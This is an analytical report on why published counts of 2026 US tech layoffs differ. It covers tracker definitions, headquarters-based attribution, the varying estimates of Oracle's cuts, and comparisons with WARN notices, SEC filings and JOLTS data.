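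The firms make the data easy to use. RationalFX issued its February total in a statement with a ranking of countries, and in the spring it put its full ranking of companies on Google Drive. The company ranking is useful for publicity, but it also lets readers check individual entries.

The motive encourages frequent updates and dramatic forecasts, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong. IT Edge News' *The summer calm before the storm* (2026) reported a compiled total of nearly 165,000 layoffs by 13 August and projected nearly 104,000 more by the end of the year at the "current rate" of 736 a day.

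But 736 a day is roughly the average since 1 January, which includes Oracle's cuts in March and the heavy months of spring. The pace was much lower in the summer. TradingPlatforms' total, for example, grew by 9,462 in the 37 days from 2 July to 8 August, or about 256 a day. At that rate, the rest of the year would have added about 36,000 layoffs, roughly a third of the forecast.

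## Which companies, jobs and countries count as tech

Tech layoff totals count people who lose their jobs at tech companies, whatever work they do. They include a recruiter laid off by Meta but usually not a programmer laid off by a bank.

Amazon's 16,000 job cuts in January included many people outside technical work. Washington Retail's *Amazon workforce reductions affect Washington state and Seattle tech sector* reports that more than half of the positions cut, apparently in Washington state, were in the core product and engineering organizations. Software developers were the largest group, but the cuts also included people in sales, marketing and human resources.

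Some small trackers also count technical staff at employers outside the tech industry. CodeSunset's *Tech Layoff Tracker* covers "tech departments within non-tech companies" and lists the bank Citi. InterviewPal's *Tech Layoffs Tracker* (2026) has entries for "Walmart Tech" and NIST, a US government agency that sets technical standards. Challenger and Lee classify whole companies instead.

### What makes a company "tech"

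Lee told the online magazine Slate in January 2023 that he had no strict definition of a tech company. He considered a company that sells software obviously tech, and he usually included companies that had raised venture capital. He added that he might change his mind.

The venture capital test depends on how a company raised its money, not on what it sells, so a lender that started with venture capital can be on Lee's list while an older lender with the same business is not. Lee told Axios in *Sign of the times* (2022) that, in the summer of 2022, layoffs had mostly hit fintech (financial technology), lending, crypto and real estate companies. His list also includes the carmaker Lucid Motors.

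Challenger counts only the cuts it labels Technology as tech. It lists FinTech and Media separately, with 15,034 and 6,305 cuts through November, according to Blumenfeld. Adding FinTech alone would raise the tech total of 178,450 by 8 percent.

TradingPlatforms uses a much wider definition of tech. Its spring list included Disney, the telecom companies Telstra and Ericsson, the chip equipment maker ASML and the healthcare software company CoverMyMeds, according to Oman Observer. Challenger would probably put most of these in categories other than tech.

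The table shows how a wider definition of tech would change the numbers in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *AI Drives May Cuts to 97,006, Highest May Total Since 2020* (2026).

| Challenger's industry label | January to May 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 74,716 | 123,653 |
| FinTech | 1,143 | 6,403 |
| Electronics | 5,943 | 3,879 |
| Media | 4,107 | 3,390 |
| Telecommunications | 14,264 | 2,007 |
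| All five | 100,173 | 139,332 |

The four extra industries add 15,679 cuts in 2026, slightly more than June added to the tech total. Including them also lowers the increase from the year before from 66 percent to 39 percent, mainly because telecom companies had announced so many cuts in early 2025.

TrueUp's definition of a tech company is unknown. CFO Brew describes TrueUp's total as people at "tech companies" but doesn't define the term, and neither do the other articles that quote the total.

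### Companies and jobs near the boundary

The payments companies Block and PayPal pass Lee's test because they sell software. TradingPlatforms also counts them, with 4,000 job cuts at Block and about 4,760 at PayPal in 2026, according to Compare the Cloud's *Fintech layoffs in 2026 approach 10,000* (2026). IBS Intelligence reported that fintech was the fifth-largest segment in a total of 132,393 tech layoffs.

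Challenger seems to have given the two companies different labels. *Layoffs Plunge 55% to 48,307 in February* (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2026) lists just 110 FinTech cuts for February, when Block announced its layoffs. Only Education, Industrial Goods and Technology had 4,000 or more cuts that month, so Block must be under Technology. CFO Dive (2026) also named Block among the tech firms behind the rise in Challenger's count.

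Challenger probably counts PayPal under FinTech, where cuts rose from zero in April to 5,731 in May. Putting both companies in the same category would change Challenger's tech total through May by 3 or 4 percent.

Amazon counts as a tech company, but the jobs at its warehouse in Homestead, Florida, are in logistics. Amazon filed a WARN notice for about 600 job cuts there. It is converting the building and expects around 1,000 jobs to return when it reopens in 2028, according to Dayanand.

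TradingPlatforms apparently counted the 600 Homestead warehouse workers as tech layoffs. Compare the Cloud reported that its total for Amazon was 16,600, which equals the 16,000 corporate jobs plus those 600. Challenger could have listed the warehouse layoffs under Technology or Warehousing, and its published tables don't show which. Lee's test would include them because the warehouse belongs to Amazon, but it is unclear whether he entered them.

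Store closures at tech companies also raise the question of whether the lost jobs count as tech jobs. In January, Amazon filed notice of 401 layoffs in Washington state from closing Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh stores, according to Axios' *January layoffs shake Seattle tech sector* (2026).

General Motors and Walmart cut technical jobs but aren't usually considered tech companies. GM cut hundreds of IT jobs in May, and CFO Brew mentioned those cuts alongside layoffs at LinkedIn and Cisco. Challenger would normally list them under Automotive. Lee's test should exclude GM, because it mainly sells cars and isn't a venture-funded startup. It is unknown whether TrueUp counts the GM cuts.

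Walmart's case is similar. Talk Business & Politics reported the size of the cut in *Walmart cutting around 1,000 technology jobs* (2026), but Axios couldn't get a figure from the company for *Walmart to lay off, relocate employees* (2026). Walmart was also asking some employees to move. Challenger probably counted the cut, since Arkansas, where Walmart is based, had 1,150 cuts in May after only 42 in the previous four months.

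If Challenger listed the Walmart jobs under Retail, its tech total excludes them. The total would then include a software developer laid off by Amazon but not one laid off by Walmart, although both are huge retailers.

Cognizant is based in New Jersey, but more than 250,000 of its roughly 350,000 employees are in India. It plans to cut up to 15,000 jobs worldwide, and Dayanand reported that India will probably bear the largest share. TradingPlatforms counts all 15,000. Lee's list apparently has no entry of that size, although an IT services company seems close to his definition.

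Challenger could put Cognizant under Technology or under Services, which includes outsourcing firms. Challenger's total for all industries in New Jersey was 11,958 through May, so it had not recorded 15,000 Cognizant cuts there by then. It may have used a smaller number, recorded the cuts in a later month or another state, or left the plan out.

### Tech in official statistics

US government statistics have no single "tech" sector. Agencies classify each workplace by its main activity under the North American Industry Classification System, which splits the companies on these lists among several sectors:

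- Software publishers and social media companies belong to Information, along with newspapers, film studios and phone companies.
- Custom programming and IT consulting belong to Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services, along with law firms and accountants.
- Makers of computers and chips belong to Manufacturing.
- Online shops belong to Retail Trade.

The system classifies workplaces instead of companies, so it can put Amazon's sites in different industries. It counts the Homestead building as warehousing, regardless of how it classifies the company's software offices.

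Agencies classify jobs separately, under the Standard Occupational Classification. Its group for computer and mathematical occupations includes programmers at banks, carmakers and supermarkets, while a recruiter at Meta falls under business and financial operations. A count of tech layoffs by occupation would include the bank's programmer and exclude Meta's recruiter, whereas the trackers do the opposite. But the government's JOLTS survey reports layoffs by industry, not occupation.

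Official layoff figures for a broad sector are a poor substitute for a count of tech layoffs. CFO Brew cited 527,000 layoffs in March in professional and business services, which it said included "many tech roles". That one-month figure is more than two and a half times TrueUp's total for almost ten months, because the sector also includes temporary workers, cleaners and security guards.

### What "US tech layoffs" can mean

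"US tech layoffs" can mean jobs cut in the United States or jobs cut worldwide by US-based companies. Challenger's count of announcements by "U.S.-based employers" is close to the second, but it also includes planned cuts.

Counting Amazon's January layoffs by where the company is based gives a very different number from counting them by where the jobs were. The 16,000 jobs were spread around the world. Only 2,198 of them, or 14 percent, were in the Seattle area, according to Halverson's *Amazon lays off almost 2,200 Seattle-area employees*.

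Challenger, Gray & Christmas nevertheless seems to have counted all 16,000 of Amazon's corporate job cuts under Washington state. Its *Job Cuts Surge in January* (2026) lists 19,526 cuts there. If only about 2,200 of those were Amazon's corporate jobs, other employers would have had to announce more than 17,000, which is very unlikely because the whole state had 374 cuts in December and 1,221 in February.

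Dell appears to be another example. Helhoski and VanderKnyff reported that it had cut its global staff by 10 percent, and these cuts made up most of the technology total in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Layoffs Rise 25% to 60,620 in March* (2026). Texas, where Dell has its headquarters, had 15,793 cuts in March, after 1,560 in January and February combined.

Readers can easily mistake layoffs counted by headquarters state for local job losses. Michigan Public's *Michigan lost more jobs in January than every state but one* (2026) reported 19,714 jobs lost in the state, based on Challenger's table. That number probably includes all of Dow's roughly 4,500 cuts worldwide, because Dow is based there.

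The compiled lists count layoffs worldwide and give a US share. In February, RationalFX attributed 24,600 of 30,700 layoffs, or 80 percent, to US-based tech companies, according to IT Edge News (2026). TradingPlatforms put the US share at 77 percent in April.

Both shares depend mostly on where companies are headquartered. RationalFX's US figure includes all of Amazon's 16,000 cuts. TradingPlatforms' US figure must include most or all of Oracle's 25,254, even though Oracle also laid off people in India, Canada and Mexico. The list had only 2,040 layoffs for India across all companies.

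The figures for smaller countries follow the same pattern. TradingPlatforms' total for Austria was 2,000, the same as the worldwide cut at the Austrian chipmaker ams OSRAM. RationalFX listed 60 layoffs in the British Virgin Islands, where many companies register but few tech workers live. When the British bank Monzo closed its US office and cut about 50 American employees, Compare the Cloud's article on the fintech count listed the cut under Europe.

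Assigning layoffs to countries by company headquarters is convenient for compilers because companies often don't announce where the jobs they cut are. Block, for example, operates in North America, Europe, Australia and Japan, and Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear which employees would be laid off where. WARN notices give locations, but only for sites in the US.

If companies based in the US made 77 to 80 percent of the 196,349 layoffs in TrueUp's worldwide count, a US-only count would be roughly 151,000 to 157,000. But their share was only two-thirds in a list covering most of 2025, according to IEEE ComSoc, and at that rate the count would be about 131,000.

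The number of jobs located in the US is probably lower still, but the published data aren't detailed enough to calculate it. If half of Oracle's 25,254 layoffs were abroad, the US share of TradingPlatforms' April total would fall from 77 to 61 percent. Counting cuts by foreign companies at their American offices, such as the roughly 50 jobs Monzo cut, would raise the share.

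## How one layoff gets several sizes

On 31 March 2026 Oracle began laying off employees in the United States, India, Canada, Mexico and other countries without saying how many. Lists of tech layoffs have since given figures ranging from about 21,000 to 30,254. None of these is Oracle's own count of the people it dismissed.

### Where the 30,000 came from

The number predates the layoff. Analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen had suggested that cutting 20,000 to 30,000 employees could free up $8 billion to $10 billion in cash, according to *Oracle Slashes Thousands of Jobs to Fuel AI Infrastructure Buildout* (2026). They were estimating the savings from a cut of that size, not counting layoffs.

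When the termination emails went out, The Next Web (2026) gave the same range as TD Cowen's estimate of the actual cuts and said that was roughly 18 percent of Oracle's 162,000 employees. Only the top of the range matches that percentage, since the bottom, 20,000, would be about 12 percent. CNBC's sources spoke only of "thousands", according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Oracle Cuts Thousands of Jobs in Latest Sign of Tough Times*, and Oracle declined to comment.

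Later accounts often repeated the 30,000 figure without the uncertainty. Helhoski and VanderKnyff wrote that Oracle laid off 30,000 workers on 6 April. In June, Semjonova cited a WARN notice for nearly 30,000 layoffs in an article on the website Salesforce Ben. That can't be right, because WARN notices cover only US sites. Oracle's notices for this round covered roughly 700 people in California, according to People Matters (2026), and 491 in Seattle, according to daily.dev (2026).

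The trackers chose different points in TD Cowen's range. Layoffs.fyi and TrueUp used 30,000, while InterviewPal used 25,000, the midpoint.

Skillsyncer's count of 30,254 and the TradingPlatforms and RationalFX counts of 25,254 each include an extra 254 people who probably lost their jobs in 2025. On 21 January 2026, Storyboard18's *Oracle to cut over 250 jobs in Bay Area* reported 254 coming layoffs in Redwood City, Pleasanton and Santa Clara. But Asianet Newsable's *Oracle cuts over 200 jobs in California as earnings release nears* had already reported 187, 36 and 31 layoffs in the same three cities, also 254 in total, effective 3 November. LayoffCheck lists the notice under September 2025. Storyboard18 seems to have mistaken an old notice for a new one, and the compilers then added it to their 2026 totals.

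TradingPlatforms still listed 25,254 layoffs for Oracle on 26 June, according to HR Dive (2026), and 25,754 on 2 July. Dayanand linked the increase to a round of about 600 layoffs in Romania, although the entry had grown by only 500. Oracle had published its new headcount by then, but the compilers didn't switch to it. IT Edge News still gave 25,754 in August.

| People | Where the number appears | Probable origin |
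|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | TrueUp; Layoffs.fyi in the spring | Top of TD Cowen's range |
| 30,254 | Skillsyncer | Top of the range, plus 254 from an old notice |
| 25,000 | InterviewPal | Middle of TD Cowen's range |
| 25,254 | TradingPlatforms and RationalFX | Middle of the range, plus 254 from an old notice |
| 25,754 | TradingPlatforms from July | 25,254, plus 500 after the layoffs in Romania |
| About 21,000 | Layoffs.fyi by September | Net fall in Oracle's headcount over a year |

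### What the fall of 21,000 measures

Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual filing to the US securities regulator, lists approximately 141,000 full-time employees on 31 May 2026, with 49,000 in the US and 92,000 abroad. A year earlier, the company had about 162,000. The Register, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Oracle Laid Off (Tens of?) Thousands of People in March*, split the earlier total into 58,000 in the US and 104,000 abroad. Headcount therefore fell by about 9,000 in the US and 12,000 abroad.

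News outlets quickly reported the fall in Oracle's headcount as a number of layoffs. The Next Web's *Oracle cut 21,000 jobs this year* (2026) called it a net reduction in the text but not in the headline. Engadget's *Oracle laid off 21,000 employees over the past year* (2026) treated it as a firmer count of the layoffs announced by email in March, which earlier reports had put at 10,000 to 30,000. eWeek's *2026 Layoffs Tracker* (2026) described 21,000 as more than previously reported, although eWeek had reported about 30,000 two months earlier.

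Hiring and voluntary departures also change the headcount, so a net fall of 21,000 is consistent with very different numbers of layoffs. For example, if Oracle hired 15,000 people and 10,000 left voluntarily, it laid off 26,000. If it hired 5,000 and 12,000 left voluntarily, it laid off 14,000.

Oracle was hiring. CRN's *Oracle Layoffs Hit Employees With OCI, Media Services, Sovereign Cloud* reported during an earlier round of layoffs that the company was still recruiting for its cloud business. Oracle also said in the filing that it had filled 20 percent of its open non-entry-level positions internally, so it presumably hired outsiders for most of the rest.

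Layoffs must still account for a large part of the fall. Oracle spent $1.84 billion on severance and other exit costs during the year, up from $374 million the year before, according to Cyprus Mail's *Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs in fiscal 2026 amid AI-driven transition* (2026). That averages about $88,000 each for 21,000 people or $61,000 each for 30,000. Either average is possible for a company that pays severance in dozens of countries, so we can't tell from the total how many people it covered.

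The fiscal year also includes an earlier round of layoffs, in which Oracle planned to cut more than 3,000 positions worldwide. Eurofound, an EU agency that records large restructurings, dates that round to 5 September 2025. The California layoffs from March took effect on 1 June 2026, one day after Oracle measured its headcount, so those roughly 700 people may still be among the 141,000.

When Lee lowered Oracle's entry on Layoffs.fyi from 30,000 to about 21,000, he replaced an estimate of one round of layoffs with the net change in headcount over twelve months. The new number has a better source, but it may be further from the number of people Oracle laid off in 2026.

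### Oracle in Challenger's count

Challenger, Gray & Christmas noted in its *March 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) that Oracle had reportedly begun layoffs but had not released a total. Challenger's tech total for March was 18,720, too small to include a cut of 30,000 or even 21,000. That total includes nearly 11,000 cuts at Dell, which leaves fewer than 8,000 for all other tech companies.

Oracle's layoffs probably entered the count in April. The company is based in Texas, and subtracting the published totals gives 19,712 cuts for the state that month, compared with 2,015 in May and 2,012 in June. WARN notices filed in Texas in April covered only 4,596 workers, according to WARN Firehose's *Monthly WARN Layoff Report* (2026), so they don't explain the jump.

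The industry figures also suggest, but don't confirm, that Oracle caused most of the Texas jump. Blumenfeld gives 33,361 tech cuts for April, while no other industry had more than 9,149, so a single cut large enough to cause most of the jump must have come from a tech company. An Oracle entry of around 15,000 would fit. If Challenger listed the whole cut under Texas, its figure must be below TD Cowen's low estimate of 20,000, which is more than the state's total.

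Challenger, Gray & Christmas didn't add the 21,000 when Oracle disclosed it on 22 June. The firm recorded only 15,503 tech cuts in the whole country that month.

Challenger had treated Dell differently from Oracle. It took Dell's cut of nearly 11,000 from the company's annual filing, so that figure is apparently a fall in headcount too. Dell's fiscal year ends around the end of January, so most of those jobs disappeared in 2025 even though they are in the 2026 total. Challenger may have left out Oracle's disclosed fall because it had already counted part of it in April.

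### Amazon, Microsoft and Meta

Amazon announced 14,000 job cuts in October 2025 and about 16,000 more in January 2026. Compare the Cloud describes the January cuts as the second phase of the same downsizing, so it is fair to put the whole plan at about 30,000. But only the January cuts belong in a 2026 total. A list that enters all 30,000 under 2026 includes 14,000 people who are already in the 2025 totals.

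RationalFX counted Amazon's 2025 and 2026 layoffs separately. IT Edge News' *Amazon Accounts for Over Half of 2026's Global Tech Layoffs* (2026) gives its figures as 19,555 for 2025 and 16,000 for early 2026. On TradingPlatforms' list, Amazon's 2026 figure later rose to 16,600 and then to 17,094, according to Compare the Cloud's *AI Drove More Than Half of 2026's Tech Layoffs* (2026). The first 600 added may not all be warehouse workers in Florida, because Oman Observer's *Tech layoffs at 93,000 in 4 months of 2026* (2026) also mentions staff in Amazon's robotics unit.

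In April, Microsoft offered voluntary retirement to about 7 percent of its US workforce, or nearly 8,750 people, according to StrongYes' *Tech layoffs 2026 reflect workforce cuts* (2026). That is the number of people who could accept the offer. A count of layoffs should include none of them, because leaving was voluntary, but a count of job cuts could include those who accepted if Microsoft didn't replace them.

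Challenger seems to have counted everyone who received the offer. Washington state, where Microsoft has its headquarters, had 9,646 cuts in April, compared with 1,281 in March and 2,214 in May. Challenger also recorded 9,295 cuts under Voluntary Severance/Buyouts in April, after only 361 in the first quarter. Some of those buyouts may have gone to federal workers, since the District of Columbia had 8,768 cuts that month, so the buyout figure alone is weak evidence. But combined with the jump in Washington state, it suggests that Microsoft is the most likely explanation.

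It is unclear how many people accepted. If a third did, Challenger's tech total would be about 5,800 too high, even as a count of job cuts. The figure for Microsoft's separate layoffs in July also varies, from roughly 4,800 in most reports to 5,500 in a Compare the Cloud headline.

On 23 April Meta announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs and close 6,000 open roles. Together these make about 14,000 positions, but nobody held the open roles, so only about 8,000 people lose a job. TradingPlatforms left out the open roles. Its figure of 10,400 for Meta is the 8,000 plus about 2,400 layoffs from January and March.

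CME Group notes that Challenger's job cuts can include unfilled openings, so Challenger may have counted the vacancies. California, Meta's home state, had 8,645 cuts in April, too few to include 14,000 from Meta. Even 8,000 would leave only 645 for all other employers in the state. Challenger may therefore have waited until May, when Meta's layoffs took effect. California had 35,101 cuts that month, enough to include either number.

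### Cuts announced only as a percentage

Some companies announce layoffs as a percentage of their staff without giving a number. BeInCrypto (2026) lists three such cuts in the cryptocurrency industry: about 30 percent at Gemini, 12 percent at Crypto.com and 25 percent at the Algorand Foundation. Layoffs.fyi and Skillsyncer in effect count such cuts as zero.

PayPal planned to cut roughly a fifth of its workforce. TradingPlatforms lists the cut as about 4,760 jobs, which is exactly 20 percent of 23,800, a number that looks like a rounded headcount. It may have multiplied that headcount by 20 percent to get its figure.

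The accuracy of such estimates depends on both the percentage and the headcount. An error of one percentage point changes the estimate by 1,620 people at a company of Oracle's former size, but by only about 29 at the trading platform Robinhood, where 10 percent of staff was roughly 290 people. The headcount may also be months old.

Repeated cuts make the calculation harder. The carmaker Lucid cut 12 percent of its staff early in the year and announced another 18 percent in June. The second percentage applies to a workforce that had already shrunk, so a compiler who adds the two and gets 30 percent overstates the total. At a company with 10,000 employees and no hiring in between, the two cuts would be 1,200 and 1,584 people, for a total of 2,784, or just under 28 percent.

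### How far one entry moves a total

A few entries make up most of these totals. In late April, Layoffs.fyi had counted 92,272 layoffs at 98 companies, according to eWeek's *Tech Sector Cuts 45,800 Jobs in March* (2026). eWeek calls this a first-quarter total, but LatestLY's *Tech Layoffs* (2026) gives a matching 92,000 and includes Meta's April cut. LatestLY's table lists 30,000 layoffs at Oracle, 16,000 at Amazon, 11,000 at Dell and 8,000 at Meta. These four companies account for 70 percent of the total, and the other 94 averaged 290 layoffs each.

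TradingPlatforms' longer list depends less on its largest entries, but Oracle, Amazon, Cognizant and Meta still accounted for 43 percent of the 160,377 layoffs it listed in the summer.

The next table replaces each list's Oracle entry with 21,000 and changes nothing else. That number may not be right, but Lee made the same change.

| List and date in 2026 | Published total | Oracle's entry | Total with 21,000 for Oracle |
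|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs.fyi, late April | 92,272 | 30,000 | 83,272 |
| Skillsyncer, end of April | 100,443 | 30,254 | 91,189 |
| TrueUp, mid-May | about 135,700 | 30,000 | about 126,700 |
| TradingPlatforms, 2 July | 153,965 | 25,754 | 149,211 |

With a lower count for Oracle, Skillsyncer's total would no longer support Voronoi's headline that tech had cut 100,000 jobs. If TrueUp's October total still included 30,000 for Oracle, it would fall from 196,349 to about 187,300. That drop of about 9,000 is less than a fifth of the gap between TrueUp's total and the 140,000 in the Financial Times, so the size of Oracle's layoff alone can't explain the gap.

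In September, Layoffs.fyi's 2026 count was only 699 above its 2025 total. If Lee had used 20,000 for Oracle, the bottom of TD Cowen's range, the 2026 count would still have been below that total.

One company may also explain most of the increase from "over 120,000" to "about 140,000" in Challenger's own series. New Jersey had 12,688 cuts in June, more than in the previous five months combined. Technology was the only industry with more than 4,296 cuts that month, so if one announcement caused the jump, it came from a tech company. The obvious candidate is Cognizant, a New Jersey company that planned up to 15,000 cuts. New Jersey had averaged about 2,400 cuts a month over the previous five months, so Challenger would have counted roughly 10,000 for Cognizant, or two-thirds of the 15,503 tech cuts it added in June.

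## The totals compared on the same date and with government records

The 140,000 in the Financial Times is Challenger's count of 139,156 through June, and the 196,000 on TechRepublic is TrueUp's count of 196,349 on 23 October. The two counts differ by 57,193, but more than half of that gap disappears if both run to the end of October.

The table gives the closest reading of each count at two dates.

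| Count | End of June 2026 | Late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger, Gray & Christmas | 139,156 (30 June) | 171,501 (31 October) |
| TrueUp | nearly 160,000 (26 June) | 196,349 (23 October) |
| Layoffs.fyi | 121,462 (late June) | missing (123,305 on 2 September) |
| TradingPlatforms | 153,965 (2 July) | missing (163,427 on 8 August) |

TrueUp's June figure comes from eWeek, which printed it next to Challenger's total of more than 123,000. Challenger's total only covered cuts through 31 May, so the gap was about 36,000. Five days later, Challenger reported 15,503 cuts for June, which narrowed the gap by that amount.

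Oman Observer's *Global tech workforce shrinks by over 156,000 jobs* (2026) gives a different June figure for TradingPlatforms, 156,975 for the first half of the year, and projects 290,842 for all of 2026. But the projection only works if the count covers 197 days (156,975 ÷ 197 × 365 = 290,842), which would end it on 16 July, so the 2 July reading is closer to the end of June. HR Dive reported that TradingPlatforms also takes entries from TrueUp and Layoffs.fyi, so its total falling between theirs doesn't confirm either one.

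The September Layoffs.fyi total in Free Press Journal does not reliably indicate the site's October total, because Lee had just lowered his count by thousands and could have done so again.

At the end of June, the four counts ranged from about 121,000 to 160,000. That gap of almost 39,000 is about half the 76,000 gap between the lowest and highest figures in the news.

### Splitting the gap of 57,193

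Challenger's total rose from 139,156 at the end of June to 171,501 at the end of October. The increase of 32,345 is a fair estimate of what the later date adds, and it makes up 57 percent of the gap between Challenger's June total and TrueUp's total. The other 24,848 is the difference between TrueUp and Challenger at nearly the same date, so it comes from what they count and how they count it.

The split changes somewhat if it is based on TrueUp's growth. TrueUp's total rose by about 36,000 between 26 June and 23 October, which is 64 percent of the gap and leaves about 21,000 to be explained by scope and method. Neither split is more correct, and they differ because TrueUp's total grew slightly faster than Challenger's over those four months.

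The October readings are also eight days apart. TrueUp's count had grown by about 292 people a day since 10 August. At that pace, it would have reached about 198,700 by 31 October, and the remainder would be about 27,000 instead of 24,848. The real number could be higher or lower because layoffs come in bursts. Gonzales mentions October cuts at eBay, Netflix and Electronic Arts, for example.

This assumes that neither firm changed its older entries between June and October. If TrueUp had lowered its Oracle count from 30,000 to 21,000 in the summer, as Lee did on Layoffs.fyi, the rise of 36,000 would understate new layoffs by 9,000.

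The gap between TrueUp's and Challenger's totals varied much more earlier in the year. It was about 49,000 at the end of March, when TrueUp's total was almost twice Challenger's, 34,000 at the end of April, and about 21,000 at the end of June. TrueUp counted 30,000 layoffs at Oracle in March, while Challenger apparently counted Oracle's in April and used a smaller number. Challenger also seems to have recorded Meta's cuts in May, a month after TrueUp.

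The ratio between the two totals also varies, so it can't be used to convert one into the other. TrueUp's 2025 total was 59 percent higher than Challenger's, but as of late October its 2026 total was only 14 percent higher.

### What makes up the remaining 25,000

Challenger leaves out companies based outside the US, and that alone could explain more than the whole remaining difference. If US-based companies made 77 to 80 percent of the layoffs on TrueUp's list, as they did on the compiled lists, companies based elsewhere made 39,000 to 45,000 of them.

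Three other differences have a rough size:

| Difference | Effect on TrueUp's lead | Possible size |
|---|---|---|
| Companies based outside the US | Widens it | 39,000 to 45,000 |
| FinTech, which Challenger lists separately | Widens it | Up to about 15,000, if TrueUp counts all of it |
| Oracle | Widens it | At least 10,000, if TrueUp still lists 30,000 |
| Microsoft's voluntary retirement offer | Narrows it | Up to about 8,750, if TrueUp leaves it out |

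The FinTech figure is Blumenfeld's count of 15,034 through November. The Oracle figure is a minimum because Challenger recorded only 19,712 cuts in Texas in April across all employers.

Even without FinTech, and with the low estimate for foreign companies, these numbers would put TrueUp about 41,000 ahead of Challenger, but it was only 24,848 ahead. Either TrueUp lists fewer foreign layoffs than the compiled lists do, or Challenger includes about 16,000 tech cuts that TrueUp omits or records as smaller.

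Challenger probably counts more cuts per US company than lists based on press reports. In 2025 its tech total was about 27,000 higher than Crunchbase's count for US-based tech companies. Challenger counts multi-year plans in full and includes buyouts, and it may include vacancies.

Challenger doesn't publish its list of companies, so the public data don't allow a more precise split. Some layoffs also belong in two rows of the table. For example, Challenger leaves layoffs at a British fintech company out of its tech total both because the company is British and because it is in fintech.

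### What WARN notices cover

Government records offer a check on the totals that doesn't depend on press reports. WARN notices are the most direct, because each one gives a site, a date and an expected number of workers.

The federal law applies to employers with at least 100 employees. According to Krolikowski and Lunsford, they must give 60 days' written notice in two situations:

- An employer closes a site and 50 or more full-time workers lose their jobs.
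- An employer lays off at least 500 full-time workers at a site, or 50 to 499 if they make up at least a third of the workforce.

The one-third rule exempts many large layoffs. For instance, a software company with 2,000 people at its only office could dismiss 400 without giving federal notice, because 400 is less than 500 and less than a third of 2,000. A company with several offices of that size could do the same at each one, still without giving notice. Some states have stricter rules. New York requires 90 days' notice and covers smaller firms and layoffs.

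Employers don't always file the WARN notices the law requires. The penalty is up to 60 days of back pay and benefits, but LayoffTracker (2026), a website that compiles state WARN filings, describes enforcement as uneven. Krolikowski and Lunsford cite a 2003 government audit, which found that the law covered about a quarter of mass layoffs and plant closings. Employers gave notice in about a third of the covered cases, or roughly one in twelve of all mass layoffs and plant closings.

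WARN notices can leave out many layoffs. At Oracle, for example, US headcount fell by about 9,000 in the year to May, but the company's WARN notices for 2026 cover fewer than 1,300 people. Some of the drop came from resignations and an earlier round of layoffs, but these are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

The count also depends on how a compiler treats amended notices. An employer may file a notice for 300 layoffs and later revise it to 200. Krolikowski and Lunsford keep the original notice and drop the revision, so they would count 300. LayoffTracker counts the event once and follows the state's corrections, so it would probably count 200. Someone who added both filings would get 500.

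LayoffTracker's *Layoffs in 2026* (2026) lists 3,052 WARN notices from 1,569 companies, covering 271,382 workers in all industries, by around late July. Challenger counted 477,033 job cuts in all industries through July. The WARN total would be lower even if employers filed every notice the law requires, because the notices cover only larger layoffs at US sites, while Challenger appears to include jobs abroad and plans that run for years.

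A WARN total for tech alone would be more useful here, but LayoffTracker hasn't finished assigning industries to companies, which is a major gap. The data is also missing Arkansas, New Hampshire and Wyoming, which don't publish their notices, though this probably matters little for tech. Some other states publish only every quarter.

### WARN notices and SEC filings as early signals

Krolikowski and Lunsford estimate that WARN notices accounted for only about 1.5 percent of private-sector layoffs and discharges, even if every notice led to the layoffs it described. They still found that the notices help predict unemployment.

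They collected almost 75,000 notices from 33 states, affecting more than 8 million workers, and used 28 of the states in their analysis. The oldest records date from 1990. They added up the workers in the notices for each state and month, using the notice date instead of the layoff date, and adjusted the totals for seasonal patterns.

They first compared the states' WARN totals with later changes in each state's labor market. When the number of workers under notice rose, unemployment tended to rise afterward and employment tended to fall. The link was strongest over two months, which fits the 60-day rule.

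Next they combined the states into one national index. They used a dynamic factor model, which estimates the movement many series have in common even when some start later, because if they had added up the counts, a state whose records begin in 2006 would have looked like a sudden wave of layoffs that year. The index closely matches JOLTS layoffs at large workplaces, though it rose earlier in the 2008–09 recession.

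In their last test, Krolikowski and Lunsford used earlier data to forecast the unemployment rate at each point from 2008 to 2019, with and without the WARN index. Forecasts more than two months ahead were more accurate with the index.

The signal has weaknesses. A single employer can move a state's series, as when United Airlines filed two notices for almost 20,000 workers in the Chicago area on 1 January 2003. Notices can also give almost no warning in a crisis. Before 2020, almost two-thirds came 40 to 80 days before the layoffs, but during 2020 and 2021 most came about zero days before.

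WARN notices can predict unemployment despite their small coverage because a forecast, like the tests of Challenger's announcements, needs only the ups and downs.

In *Tracking Real Time Layoffs with SEC Filings*, Federal Reserve economists Crane, Green and colleagues (2024) used another source that arrives quickly, the 8-K filings that listed US companies send to the securities regulator when something important happens between their regular reports. They found layoffs in the text using natural language processing, apparently including large language models, and built one series for the number of layoff events and another for the number of workers.

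Both series closely followed the business cycle and other measures of layoffs. Crane and colleagues matched companies' 8-K filings with their WARN notices and found that the 8-K was sometimes available first. Their early regression results, which they call preliminary, suggested that the filings also help with forecasts.

8-K filings are useful for counting tech layoffs because they cover a whole company, regardless of how many people work at each site. But private startups don't file them, and startups make up much of Lee's list. The study also predates the 2026 layoffs, so it has no total to compare with the trackers' counts.

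### What JOLTS measures

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' JOLTS survey is broader than any tracker. Its layoffs and discharges figure counts all departures that the employer decides on. USAFacts' *How many people are laid off in the US each month?* (2026) lists temporary layoffs and dismissals for poor performance among them, as well as permanent cuts.

By this measure, US employers laid off or discharged about 12.1 million people from January to July 2026, 1.4 percent fewer than in the same months of 2025. Companies don't announce most US job losses, so Challenger's count for all industries over those seven months equals about 4 percent of the 12.1 million, and its tech count equals 1.2 percent.

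The latest figures show no general wave of layoffs. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that the layoff rate stayed at 1 percent of employment in October, near its historic lows.

The closest industry to tech in JOLTS is Information, which includes film studios and phone companies but leaves out custom programming. These are the figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 5. Layoffs and discharges levels and rates by industry and region* (2026), with September still preliminary:

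| Month | Information: layoffs and discharges | Information: rate | All US layoffs and discharges |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 38,000 | 1.3% | 1,816,000 |
| June 2026 | 54,000 | 2.0% | 1,785,000 |
| July 2026 | 38,000 | 1.4% | 1,702,000 |
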